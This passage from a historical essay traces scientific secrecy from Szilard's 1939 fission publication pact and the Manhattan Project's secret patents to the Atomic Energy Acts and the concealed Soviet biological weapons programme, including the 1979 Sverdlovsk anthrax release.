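In Britain, George Thomson warned the government and began his own experiments with uranium. Weart says the French work "perhaps" also prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium.

Weart says the pact came "within an inch of success" before failing disastrously, but "within an inch" seems generous. The French thought scientists everywhere were hunting for the neutrons, while Weart says only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. Silence might therefore have gained some time, though perhaps not much. On 23 March, days after the first French note, Cockcroft cabled Pegram that his own measurements showed more than one neutron for each one absorbed. Germany, where fission was discovered, also had physicists who could make such measurements.

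The publication helped both sides. In 1941 British scientists persuaded the American government that a bomb was practical, and Thomson passed their official report to Washington. In the interview with Grace, Wellerstein gives the British far more credit for the American bomb project than he gives the letter that Albert Einstein signed for Szilard in August 1939. If Szilard had stopped the April paper, he might have slowed the British as well as the Germans.

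### An offer to a company

In October 1939 Szilard shared the secret with a company. He needed graphite for an experiment, and he had not yet decided whether industry or the government should develop nuclear energy. He met W. F. Barrett, director of research at the Union Carbon and Carbide Company, and several colleagues, and told them that a chain reaction in uranium and graphite was a serious possibility. He asked to borrow about $2,000 worth of graphite, which he could return undamaged.

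Barrett said that he was a gambling man himself, but Szilard was asking him to gamble with the stockholders' money. Szilard could not yet say what the practical applications were. The company offered to sell him the graphite at the normal price, and Szilard remembered that the letter had left him quite depressed.

So the man who worked hardest to keep the chain reaction secret was willing to tell a large chemical company about it. The company heard about a major new energy source and declined to lend $2,000 worth of material, contrary to what the argument for secrecy would lead us to expect. Firms may well exploit a technology once they can see a profit in it, but before then a government or a university has time, sometimes a long time, to set terms without secrecy.

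### Holding back papers one at a time

After the war began in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the neutral United States and Soviet Union kept publishing. Szilard had told Joliot in July that the really dangerous questions had not come up yet, and that physicists might later be able to form a "second line of defense".

Szilard began with his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating how a uranium and graphite reactor would behave, and asked the editor to delay it. With Einstein's help, he warned the White House that he would publish the paper unless the government asked him to withhold it and took some action on uranium. This got him a meeting in April. The government would not censor the physicists' work, but an admiral at the meeting suggested that they do it themselves.

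The next secret was a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. Fission releases fast neutrons, which split uranium more readily once they slow down. A reactor therefore needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons through collisions without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. The main candidates were graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that graphite absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. Then Pegram, who had voted for openness a year earlier, asked Fermi to withhold it.

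Weart believes this silence "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. They could have discovered their mistake if the American figure had been published.

The claim is plausible but hard to prove. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, gives more weight to cost. Army officials had evidence that purer graphite might work but judged heavy water cheaper. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb, since the American project eventually cost $2 billion. The silence also affected friendly scientists. French physicists had committed themselves to heavy water, and the British followed them after the fall of France and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Anderson and Fermi's result could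 have corrected them too.

In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard wrote back at once that his own reactor paper was secret. He also implied, with considerable exaggeration, that an official move to withhold papers was under way. Turner agreed to delay.

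Weeks later, the *Physical Review* of 15 June printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step in the process Turner predicted. They had not noticed the connection with bombs. Szilard could talk to the people he knew were working on fission, but he had no way of reaching researchers who did not know their results were dangerous.

### A committee that worked

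The Berkeley letter drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped settle the matter. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner. On behalf of a new National Research Council committee, he was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His subcommittee reviewed the papers by post, allowed harmless ones to be published and restricted the rest to a small number of researchers. Within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful and stresses that it was entirely voluntary.

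Breit's plan worked partly because France was collapsing and few physicists still thought the danger was imaginary. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan was also better designed than Szilard's, because it needed the cooperation of a handful of editors rather than every laboratory, and physicists no longer had to wonder whether a rival would publish first. Breit also promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original dates and a note acknowledging their public spirit. However, the committee covered only American journals and had no say over what Soviet physicists published.

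In the interview with Grace, Wellerstein calls this self-censorship Szilard's most important contribution. It gave physicists their first serious system of security review, which later became part of wartime government secrecy. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary.

### What the silence gave away

Keeping research secret can show outsiders where to look. In late January 1939 a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram from Halban by mistake, and Weart reports that Szilard learned what it said: "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard guessed at once that Joliot was working on fission. He misread the telegram, because the colleague it was meant for had left Paris before Joliot started his fission experiments, but the French were working on fission by the time Szilard made his guess. The guess led him to write the letter of 2 February.

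He drew a similar conclusion about Germany. In April 1940 he wrote to Joliot that the Germans were reportedly preventing publications on uranium and continuing the work in secret. He took this as a reason for French and American physicists to reconsider their own policy.

In the best-known case, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov is said to have looked through foreign journals in early 1942, noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared, and written to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Breit's committee could not easily have prevented this by allowing more papers to be published, because most of the physicists who might have written them had gone into war work. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so it is hard to say how much Flerov's letter added.

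## Government ownership of atomic knowledge after 1942

Breit's committee decided which fission papers American journals could print, but it had no say in who would own the inventions. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the US government's wartime science agency, took up that question. Bush took charge of uranium research in 1941, and the Army took over most of it during the next two years as the Manhattan Project. He had made his name in the early radio industry, where he saw many patent battles, and he did not want private owners fighting over atomic energy. The government therefore tried to take legal possession of the work while also hiding it from Germany.

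### Secret patents

The French physicists who had published on neutrons in 1939 also applied for patents on a nuclear reactor, first in Europe and then in the United States. Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, identifies their American application as the reason Bush began censoring patents. If the Patent Office granted the application, it would publish a description of a reactor and give foreigners a claim over American reactors. If the government contested the application, officials would have to discuss a secret project in public.

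In March 1942 Bush asked the Commissioner of Patents for advice. The commissioner pointed to a recently revived First World War law that allowed him to order an application kept secret. The order put the application "to sleep", as one participant said, and nobody would examine or publish it until the order ended. In 1959 a court rejected the French claims because the applications did not explain well enough how to build the device.

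Bush also wanted the government to hold its own patents. In the summer of 1942 President Roosevelt directed the government to control as much of the project as possible through patents. Captain Robert Lavender, a retired naval officer, led the lawyers who carried this out. They read laboratory notebooks, interviewed scientists and wrote up inventions "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb". By the end of 1946, according to the project's official history, Manhattan District (1946), they had recorded 5,600 inventions, approved 2,100 for patenting and filed about 1,260 applications in the United States. The physicist Philip Morrison recalled signing over his rights to a patent on the bomb itself for a dollar, which the government never paid him.

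Picker (2014), a law professor, agrees with Wellerstein that the government's real aim in patenting atomic inventions was almost certainly to control the field after the war. In the statement he issued after Hiroshima, the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, presented patent control as a way to keep the weapon from the enemy, but a patent could not have stopped an enemy from building a bomb. In *Patenting the bomb* (2008), his main study of the subject, Wellerstein calls the patent programme an improvised attempt at legal control, made when the technology was new and essentially unregulated.

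In September 1942, Bush wrote to Sir John Anderson, the British minister responsible for atomic research, about who should own the patents. He thought agreement between countries would be easier if governments held them, because it would then be less likely to be "complicated by reason of private interest in the outcome". He also expected that nobody would be able to use the inventions in either country without a government licence. The blog post *The "patent control policy" of World War II and US 2,852,687* (2009) reproduces part of the letter.

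Toronto had used its insulin patent in much the same way. But an inventor normally has to publish an invention in exchange for a temporary monopoly. Toronto did so, at least in part, while the US government wanted the monopoly without publishing. One application, filed in September 1945 for a chemical process used in enriching uranium, stayed secret until 2003. The Patent Office granted the patent in 2004, and its term began only then.

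### Scientists and universities with claims of their own

The programme also took control away from scientists who might have used it to restrain the government. Szilard had hoped in 1936 that patents would give physicists some influence over a dangerous industry. During the war he tried to use his rights in the reactor to gain a say in how the Army ran the project. General Leslie Groves, its military head, told him to sign them over or leave, and Szilard signed. Kestenbaum's *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb* (2008), an NPR report, describes the dispute as being over payment for his earlier patent on the chain reaction. Szilard may have wanted both money and influence, but Wellerstein's account fits his earlier letters better.

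The government had more trouble with plutonium. Glenn Seaborg and three colleagues at the University of California had done the fundamental work before they signed an OSRD contract, so the government did not automatically own it. Both the inventors and the university's governing board wanted the patents, although only a couple of board members knew what they covered. At one point Bush filed a cross-reference sheet on the university's claim, reading "See: Dictator". The scientists and the university gave up their claims for the rest of the war. In 1955 the government paid each inventor $100,000, far more than the usual one dollar but much less than the patents would have been worth on a commercial market.

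### The companies inside the secret

The government could not build the bomb without large companies. Du Pont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Secrecy let the government choose which companies learned about the technology, but it did not keep the technology from all of them. Patent clauses in the contracts limited what the chosen companies could own afterwards.

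Under a common type of OSRD contract, a company could keep the patents on its inventions and give the government a free licence for defence purposes. After Roosevelt's directive, Lavender's lawyers renegotiated these contracts, with retroactive effect, so that a government officer decided who owned each invention. They made concessions to firms that brought their own expertise. A firm that adapted its standard products to the project could keep the sole licence to use its inventions outside atomic energy. If the work involved more research and more government secrets, the firm got only a non-exclusive licence. General Electric asked to own any invention that was not important to the project, while Du Pont insisted on keeping no patent rights from its work at Hanford.

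These terms were a fairly good defence against a private monopoly. They resembled Toronto's licences, except that the public could not read them. But the companies kept the experience their engineers had gained in running reactors and separation plants, which a contract could not remove.

The programme also had a conflict of interest. Lavender's office filed the government's patent applications and drafted the OSRD's recommendations on which outside inventors' applications should stay secret, so his staff could have copied an outsider's idea into a government patent. To prevent this, other technical staff read the outsiders' applications, and Lavender's staff were forbidden to look at them. According to Manhattan District, his staff observed the rule scrupulously, but an inventor under a secrecy order had no way to check.

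The patents also weakened the secrecy around the bomb. Workers elsewhere on the project used code names and knew only what their own jobs required, but the patent lawyers used real names and combined information from across the project. Wellerstein (2013) concludes in *Death of a patent clerk* that their division held more technical secrets in one place than any other part of the project. Some people also worried that a spy could apply for a patent on a nuclear invention and learn from the secrecy order that the government was interested in the subject, though apparently no spy tried it.

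In February 1946 Lavender assured a Senate committee that patent applications covered the bomb and that the government need not fear infringement suits. Wellerstein told NPR that, as far as he could tell, the patents had basically no effect on the course of history. That seems right about the patents, but their aim of keeping private owners from controlling atomic energy soon became law.

### The Smyth Report

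The Army released a history of the project on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Its author, the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, argued in the preface that citizens were responsible for national policy and had to be informed to handle it wisely.

Groves had another reason to publish the Smyth Report. Thousands of people had worked on the project and would want to talk about it once the war ended. An official account told them what they could discuss, and the Army could treat everything else as secret. The report is a good example of controlled disclosure because the government chose its contents and date, even though anyone could buy a copy. The government also told the whole public at once what it would otherwise have had to keep from spreading as rumour.

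Under the Army's rules, the report could include facts that helped readers understand the project if competent scientists either already knew them or could work them out. Another rule allowed facts that about 15 competent scientists could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. This was a sensible test, because hiding such facts would gain little time. The report said much more about physics than about chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, where outsiders would have found it harder to catch up.

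In the autumn of 1945 the physicist William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to fill in the gaps, learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found. They opposed scientific secrecy, and the War Department objected to their plan. In a passage reproduced in Physics Today, they argued that any physicist in any country could have learned the same things by taking the time to rework Smyth's report. If they were right, the Army had correctly judged what other physicists could deduce, but its report had also given them a starting point.

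### Bush's warning to Truman

Bush had organised much of the wartime secrecy, but he did not want it to continue after the war. In a memorandum to President Harry Truman in late September 1945, he wrote that the country had to choose between a secret arms race and international collaboration that might lead to control of the bomb. Grace's interview with Wellerstein includes excerpts from the memorandum.

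Bush mainly argued that secrecy would hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union. The government could not keep scientific knowledge from the Russians without also keeping it from most American scientists. If both countries closed off their research and relied on spies, the Soviet Union would learn a good deal from American progress and the United States would learn little in return. He also wrote that sharing the science would not give away the bomb, because the real secret lay mostly in the details of the weapon's construction and in the manufacturing processes. He concluded that "a secret race on atomic bombs can lead to a very unhappy world."

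The danger of underground development also applies to states. Bush feared that countries would build bombs without announcing them, and during the war he pressed Stimson to plan for international control before any other country had a bomb. Under that plan, the United States would have given up its own bombs. Many people, including some in the military, supported the idea until relations with the Soviet Union soured.

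Bush's position in 1945 is compatible with his patent policy, since he wanted governments to own atomic technology and scientists to discuss the science. But if the remaining secret lay in manufacturing, as he said, then contractors' employees knew much of it, and continued secrecy would keep that knowledge from the contractors' competitors as well as from the Soviet Union.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

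Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The opening declaration acknowledged that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, the economy and politics. Congress therefore put the government in charge of almost everything:

- **Materials and plants.** The AEC owned all fissile material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor. It also owned nearly all facilities for producing it, the subject of one of the sections listed in the U.S. Code (2009). Companies could run those facilities as contractors.
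- **Patents.** Section 11 of the Act, formally Public Law No. 585 (1946), barred new patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons. It revoked existing ones, with compensation. The AEC could make the owners of other important atomic patents license them in return for a royalty.
- **Information.** The Act created a category called *Restricted Data*, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power. Such data was secret unless the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm.

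The Act also dealt with the dangers of commercial use. Once a civilian use became practical, the AEC had to report to the President on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President would send the report to Congress, and the AEC could not issue a licence until Congress had had 90 days to consider it. This procedure did not require secrecy, and it is close to what Wiener wanted for the automatic factory, where he hoped the people affected could form a policy before the machines arrived.

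The information clause went further than ordinary classification, which depends on an official's decision. Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed, even if the person who produced it had never worked for the government, and lawyers later called it "born secret". In principle, a company engineer's new idea could be a state secret. Szilard had no way to stop a laboratory outside his pact from publishing the same discovery. The 1946 Act tried to solve that problem, at least within the United States, by extending secrecy to independent rediscovery.

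According to Wellerstein, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press in February 1946 to frighten Congress into tightening the bill. The ring had obtained little of importance, but Congress did tighten the bill that spring, and Wellerstein attributes the Restricted Data clause to those changes. The law therefore restricted private ownership and information for different reasons, and only the ownership restrictions were designed to control firms.

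### Industry returns in 1954

The government monopoly over civilian atomic energy lasted eight years. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a programme to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. *Slow Neutrons* quotes Leonard Weiss's judgement that many people in government and private industry expected the programme to create a world nuclear market that the United States would dominate.

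The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened the domestic industry by letting companies build and own reactors under AEC licences, although the government continued to own the fuel until 1964. Congress kept the ban on patents for inventions useful solely in atomic weapons, which the U.S. Code traces to the 1946 Act, but lifted the ban on patents for producing fissile material. The AEC also declassified many wartime inventions. In May 1955, the Patent Office granted the government the patent on Fermi and Szilard's reactor, more than ten years after Lavender's office had filed the application.

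Secrecy had left some companies far ahead of others. In his message to Congress in February 1954, Eisenhower asked for compulsory licensing for a limited period, because the few companies with access to the government's programme might otherwise build a patent monopoly and keep newcomers out. Congress agreed to require licences on important patents applied for in the next five years.

The measure dealt with patents but could not remove the advantage some companies had gained from experience. General Electric and Westinghouse, which came to dominate the American reactor business, had both worked on reactors for the government while the field was closed. By 1954, the secrecy that accompanied state ownership had helped determine which corporations would profit, although state ownership might have reassured someone who feared corporate exploitation in 1946.

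### What secrecy orders cost

Bush had argued that secrecy would slow American science. The economist Daniel Gross later studied a related question in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), which examines about 11,000 patent applications that the US government put under secrecy orders during the Second World War. The orders stopped the Patent Office from examining the applications and barred inventors from disclosing their work or filing abroad. They were especially common in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended, so Gross could look for effects that outlasted the secrecy.

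He found that firms shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and that the change lasted until at least 1960. The orders also restricted commercial use of the inventions and held back later inventions that might have built on them. But they seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as the government wanted.

The secrecy orders reduced commercial use, which may reassure someone worried about corporate exploitation, but they limited useful and harmful uses alike and slowed people who might have improved the technology. Gross's figures mostly concern short orders on technologies other than the bomb. Many atomic patent applications stayed secret for a decade or more, so secrecy may have done more harm per invention, although fewer firms could have used each one.

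Quist gives a contrasting example in *Security Classification of Information*. After the government released its wartime research on microwave electronics and computers in 1946, the American lead in those fields reportedly grew. Quist wrote for the officials who decide what to classify in the US nuclear programme, and he accepts that some secrecy is necessary. But he thinks that unnecessary secrecy about fallout from weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to destroy public trust in the AEC.

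Fallout is a serious problem for the argument that secrecy protects the public. The AEC had kept private owners out, but its own nuclear tests exposed people to fallout, and it controlled much of the information about the hazard. The public had no company to blame and could not easily check the agency.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, explaining in general terms how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and relied on published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data no matter where Morland had found it. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse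 than the damage a mistaken ban would do to free speech.

Morland opposed nuclear weapons and wanted to show that secrecy protected their makers from public argument. He thought that as long as a few experts could declare a subject off limits, the weapons industry could continue as usual and its critics would look ignorant. He also believed that if a journalist with little scientific training could work out the secret, secrecy was no real obstacle to a foreign government. The US government dropped the case in September 1979, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article that November.

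Morland was right that the secret was weaker than officials claimed, but his case for publishing it is less convincing. Citizens could argue about the number of weapons, their cost, and the risks to workers and neighbours without knowing how a hydrogen bomb works, and a government that wanted one might have saved some time by reading the article. The public still needed information about those risks, and the officials who decided what to release belonged to the organisation critics wanted to examine. Quist describes the same difficulty in milder terms, noting that an official can claim inside knowledge supports a decision, and outsiders have to accept this because they cannot see the evidence.

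### Does secrecy corrupt the people who keep it?

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz turned this complaint into a general theory in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*. He argued that countries that develop technology openly will eventually outperform more secretive rivals, for two connected reasons.

A secret project loses outside criticism. When its members disagree about a design, they cannot easily ask independent experts to settle it. The most powerful people decide instead, and they tend to favour choices that please their superiors and avoid admitting past mistakes. This matters most on ambitious projects, which usually have to change direction several times.

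Second, secrecy hides waste and favouritism. Managers who do not have to justify their decisions to outsiders can tolerate delays, expand their budgets or reward their friends. Kantrowitz thought the damage would grow, because the people responsible for finding corruption would become used to it and carry the same habits into later projects.

The Manhattan Project was extremely secretive and still built a bomb in about three years. Kantrowitz explained this by arguing that secrecy can work for a short time. In his account, the scientists arrived from open universities with good habits of criticism, and the war discouraged them from abusing secrecy for their own careers. He expected the benefits to fade if the secrecy continued after the emergency. This limit matters because even the Army's planners had expected most atomic secrecy to end soon after the war.

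Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, accepts that secrecy has drawbacks but sees little evidence that they keep growing. He thinks anyone who claims that secrecy causes steady decay has to show it. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's research agency and many defence contractors have done secret work for decades, and he does not have the impression that they were dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The National Security Agency also probably discovered an important method of codebreaking years before academic researchers did.

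If the harm from secrecy stays roughly constant, a government can weigh it against the benefits and keep a secret for as long as it is worthwhile, but if the harm grows, every secret programme needs an end date. Lewis is right that Kantrowitz offered few examples and little evidence. Ordinary companies are also a problem for Kantrowitz's argument, since they often develop products in secret without collapsing. But companies eventually have to sell those products to customers who can reject them, while a secret government programme may never face a comparable test.

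Secrecy also limits Lewis's evidence. Organisations that hide their work can hide their failures, so an outsider's impression that they have not declined is weaker evidence than it would be for an open laboratory. Lewis admits that it is hard to separate the effects of secrecy from those of money and other changes. The atomic programme doesn't settle whether secret organisations gradually decline either. Its record on fallout supports the narrower complaint that an agency can use secrecy to avoid criticism even when it is still technically competent.

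Patent secrecy had particularly weak checks. Decades after the war, an agency head's opinion that disclosure would harm national security was still enough to keep a patent application secret, and the Patent Office could not challenge it. Agency heads had delegated this authority to more junior staff. The office did not mention the secrecy orders in its mandatory annual report to Congress or keep count of the compensation the government paid to inventors.

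## The Soviet biological weapons programme hidden behind a treaty

After August 1945 everyone knew that the United States had an atomic weapons programme, though outsiders could not check how it was run. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then denied for some twenty years that it had a programme. Vannevar Bush had feared secret arms races, but in this case the Soviet Union was competing with an American programme that had already ended.

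### What the 1972 Convention banned

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony written for Congress (Leitenberg, 2014).

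The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. The ban also covers equipment designed to deliver biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

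Britain's draft would also have banned research and let inspectors visit sites, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, lists the two remaining ways to deal with a suspected violation. Members promised to consult one another about problems, and any of them could ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union had a veto on the Council, so it could block an investigation of itself.

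### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme, just as the United States was ending its own. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of this decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Ovchinnikov told officials that the American military would probably use genetic engineering to make new weapons, and that the Soviet Union had to keep up.

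Several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had little interest in the weapons themselves. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and he wanted money and influence. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. But if the scientists were right about his motives, researchers competing for a government's money can have much the same incentive to develop a dangerous technology as a profit-seeking firm.

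Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a covert programme had continued after November 1969. They stopped only in mid-1971. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an article on a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that the deception may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg later told Congress that, judging from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained do not mention the deception, but they start in 1986, too late to settle the matter.

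Premature American disclosure also helped the programme by giving Soviet scientists ideas that they developed in secret. Leitenberg writes that they learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme, and apparently copied weapon designs from reports that the Department of Defense had carelessly published.

### Biopreparat

A top-secret order in 1971 called for a new organisation, Biopreparat, which began work in 1974. The government presented it as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and it did produce medicines and vaccines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its staff divided their efforts roughly evenly between new weapons and cures or antidotes. Other parts of the programme belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health.

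The programme also had at least seven or eight standby plants, which would start making weapons only if the government expected a major war. An outsider who visited one in peacetime might have seen an ordinary factory.

Estimates of the programme's size differ by more than a factor of two:

- In Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, Jonathan Tucker (1999) gives the figures of Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat. Alibek estimated that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons, some 40,000 of them at Biopreparat, where about 9,000 were scientists and engineers.
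- Leitenberg and Zilinskas put the total at 65,000, including support staff, according to a review of their book, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.
- The Federation of American Scientists gives a peak of 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and other sites. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities.

Some of the gap may come from whether each count included support staff, standby plants and people who worked on medicines. Nobody outside the Russian government can check, because the records from the time are still classified. Most of what historians know comes from former Biopreparat employees, and even its managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made decisions.

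Zilinskas says the programme was kept even more secret than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Very few people on the military's General Staff knew about it. Secrecy therefore hid the programme from foreign governments and from most of the Soviet officials who might have objected.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter and that staff noticed the mistake shortly afterwards. He thought hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had been blowing towards the main part of the city.

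People began falling ill on 4 April. Soviet officials said the patients had eaten contaminated meat or touched sick animals. The explanation was believable because anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that month.

Civilian doctors identified the disease on 11 April and treated patients with antibiotics and anti-anthrax serum. The false story mainly distorted the effort to protect everyone else. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how health teams disinfected kitchens, tested meat and gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households. Posters warned against uninspected meat, and officials at roadblocks confiscated and burned it. Some other measures were better suited to an airborne release. In the worst-affected district, fire brigades washed buildings and trees.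 From mid-April, clinics there vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible.

Meselson and colleagues present case records that suggest a truthful warning could have saved lives, though they do not estimate how many. Inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness. At least 41 of the 66 known deaths occurred on or after 12 April, ten days after the release. Health workers were looking for bad meat, but if the military had told doctors at once where the spores had gone, the doctors could have given antibiotics to people downwind before they fell ill.

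### What outsiders believed

In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported rumours of a germ accident. American intelligence analysts went back to satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. In March 1980 the Soviet news agency Tass published an angry denial titled "A Germ of Lying".

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to look at its evidence. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how he came to doubt the American explanation. The intelligence was mostly second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet doctors brought autopsy data to the United States and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. They attributed 79 of the cases, including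 all the deaths, to eating meat and the rest to skin infections. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

He was wrong about the cause, but the intelligence agencies had also made mistakes. Their early reports described an explosion at the laboratory, and one claimed that the authorities had barred civilian doctors from treating victims. Meselson's team later found that civilians had run the medical response with little military involvement. American analysts also thought that some victims must have eaten infected meat, because the deaths went on for so long. The Reagan administration had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but investigators could not substantiate the charge. Scientists therefore had some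 reason to distrust secret evidence from both governments.

### How Meselson's team found the cause

Meselson had asked for years to send independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. The Russian government let his team in after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they visited in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other evidence.

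They began with a government list of 68 people who had died, drawn up to compensate their families. They compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of the dead. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. This gave them 77 patients, 66 who had died and 11 who had survived.

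Next the team worked out where people had been during the day in the week of 2 April. They had both home and work locations for 66 patients. This group included survivors, so it matched the number of deaths only by coincidence. On a map, 57 of the patients fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived in it, bringing the total to 60.

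Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere helped to fix the date. They were army reservists who had attended classes at a base next to Compound 19, starting on 2 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed a northerly wind blowing along the strip for most of 2 April. The wind did not blow that way again before the first people fell ill, and rarely did during the rest of the month. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther out along the same line, the most distant about 50 km away.

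Meselson and colleagues concluded that the wind had carried spores from the military facility on 2 April. The evidence for the place and date is very strong, and contaminated meat cannot easily explain why the victims were in a line that matched one day's wind. But the map could not show what the facility had been doing. Meselson's estimate of the amount released was small enough to be consistent with defensive research, which the treaty allowed. American weapons experts thought the release must have been much larger, and Alibek said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

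### Defectors and an admission

The programme continued after the accident. Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, later said that Moscow had ordered the military to scrap the production facilities there, and that he had believed this was done. But the military had moved the work elsewhere. A publicly disclosed industrial accident might have led to an inquiry and new safety rules, but the public did not know what had happened in Sverdlovsk.

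Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. (Leitenberg dates the defection to October, Zilinskas to March.) American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied it existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it.

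Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. That February, Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He publicly acknowledged the programme that year and ordered it to stop, but he kept the officials who ran it in their posts. Russian officials have since resumed claiming that the programme was purely defensive.

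When the Soviet state collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost their jobs or stopped getting paid. Tucker reported in 1999 that Iran had offered some of them up to $5,000 a month, and that at least five had reportedly gone to work there. Leitenberg later judged that virtually no weapons technology had spread from the programme. Even so, keeping the programme secret depended on tens of thousands of people, many of whom the government could no longer pay.

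### Did the ban drive the work underground?

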